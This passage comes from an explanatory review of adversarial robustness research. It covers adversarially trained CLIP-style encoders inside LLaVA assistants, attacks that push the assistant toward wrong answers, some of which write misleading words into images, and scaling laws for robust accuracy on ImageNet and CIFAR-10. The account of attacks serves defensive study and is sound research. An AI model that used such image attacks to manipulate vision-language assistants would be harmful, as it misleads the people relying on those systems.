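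Wang and colleagues separate two of these factors. They trained one LLaVA assistant with ΔCLIP as its encoder in the ordinary way, and another on attacked images as well, which were designed to raise the language model's loss on the correct answer. The ordinary version was already more robust than LLaVA with FARE, and training on attacked images helped further, mainly against strong attacks. They report gains over earlier methods of about 30 points on captioning and 20 on question answering. With the original CLIP as the encoder, training on attacked images made the model break down completely. Malik, Naseer and Khan had a similar failure, so adversarial training of the assistant seems to need a robust encoder first.

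The attacks on the doubly trained assistant also looked different. Some images contained visible words, although the attacker had only tried to maximise the damage within the pixel limit. When small meaningless changes no longer work, writing a misleading word into the picture may be one of the best attacks left.

FARE is still much the simpler choice for a developer with a finished assistant, but someone who is about to train an assistant anyway has less reason to use it. Robust pretraining takes enormous compute, but it has to be done only once if the resulting encoder is public, and training LLaVA around that encoder should take about as long as training it around CLIP.

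### What scale does without adversarial training, and where it stops

Ordinary scaling gives no protection against small, deliberate changes. The original ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g all scored 0.0% on ImageNet at 2/255, despite up to two billion training pairs. It does help with other kinds of disturbance. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with visible changes such as noise, blur, geometric masks and artistic styles. The attacks didn't use the models' gradients. For a training set of n images, the average share of correct answers that these changes turned into wrong ones was about

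55.5 − 3.16 log₁₀ n

per cent. Ten times more data therefore lowered it by 3.2 points, and ten times more parameters lowered it by 13.4. Neither figure isolates its cause, because the models with more parameters also tended to have more data. Curation seems to matter too. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate, 10.3%, and nearly matching it took other models about 155 times as many images.

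Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 for three epochs on images covered with coloured masks. The resulting robustness carried over to masks of other shapes but not to new colours. Short fine-tuning can evidently produce fairly narrow robustness, even when the changes to the images are easy to see.

With adversarial training, more scale does bring more robustness against small changes, but it gets expensive quickly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using millions of generated images and attacks at 8/255. They fitted the loss to

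L(N, D) = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. Better generated images lower both B and E. If D is small, the second term dominates and a larger N hardly helps, which fits AdvXL's tiny gain from ViT-L to ViT-H on ImageNet.

The fit also shows how to divide extra compute between model size and data. With good images and ten times as much compute, the model should be about 3.6 times as large and the dataset about 2.7 times as large. With poor images, extra data helps less, so the best factors are 5.4 for the model and 1.9 for the dataset. Following this guidance, the team reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above the previous best.

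Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% regardless of compute. Their best model took about 10²¹ operations, and they estimate that matching people would take 10³⁰, a billion times more. That estimate is a huge extrapolation, but a small human study supports the 90% ceiling. People also misclassified about 10% of the attacked images, because the attack had changed what the images seemed to show.

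The 90% figure probably doesn't apply to CLIP-sized images. A change of 8/255 can alter the apparent subject of a blurry 32-pixel picture, whereas *RobustBench* chose 4/255 for ImageNet because a change that small should not alter the true class. AdvXL found no sign of saturation in its scaling runs, the longest of which processed five billion images.
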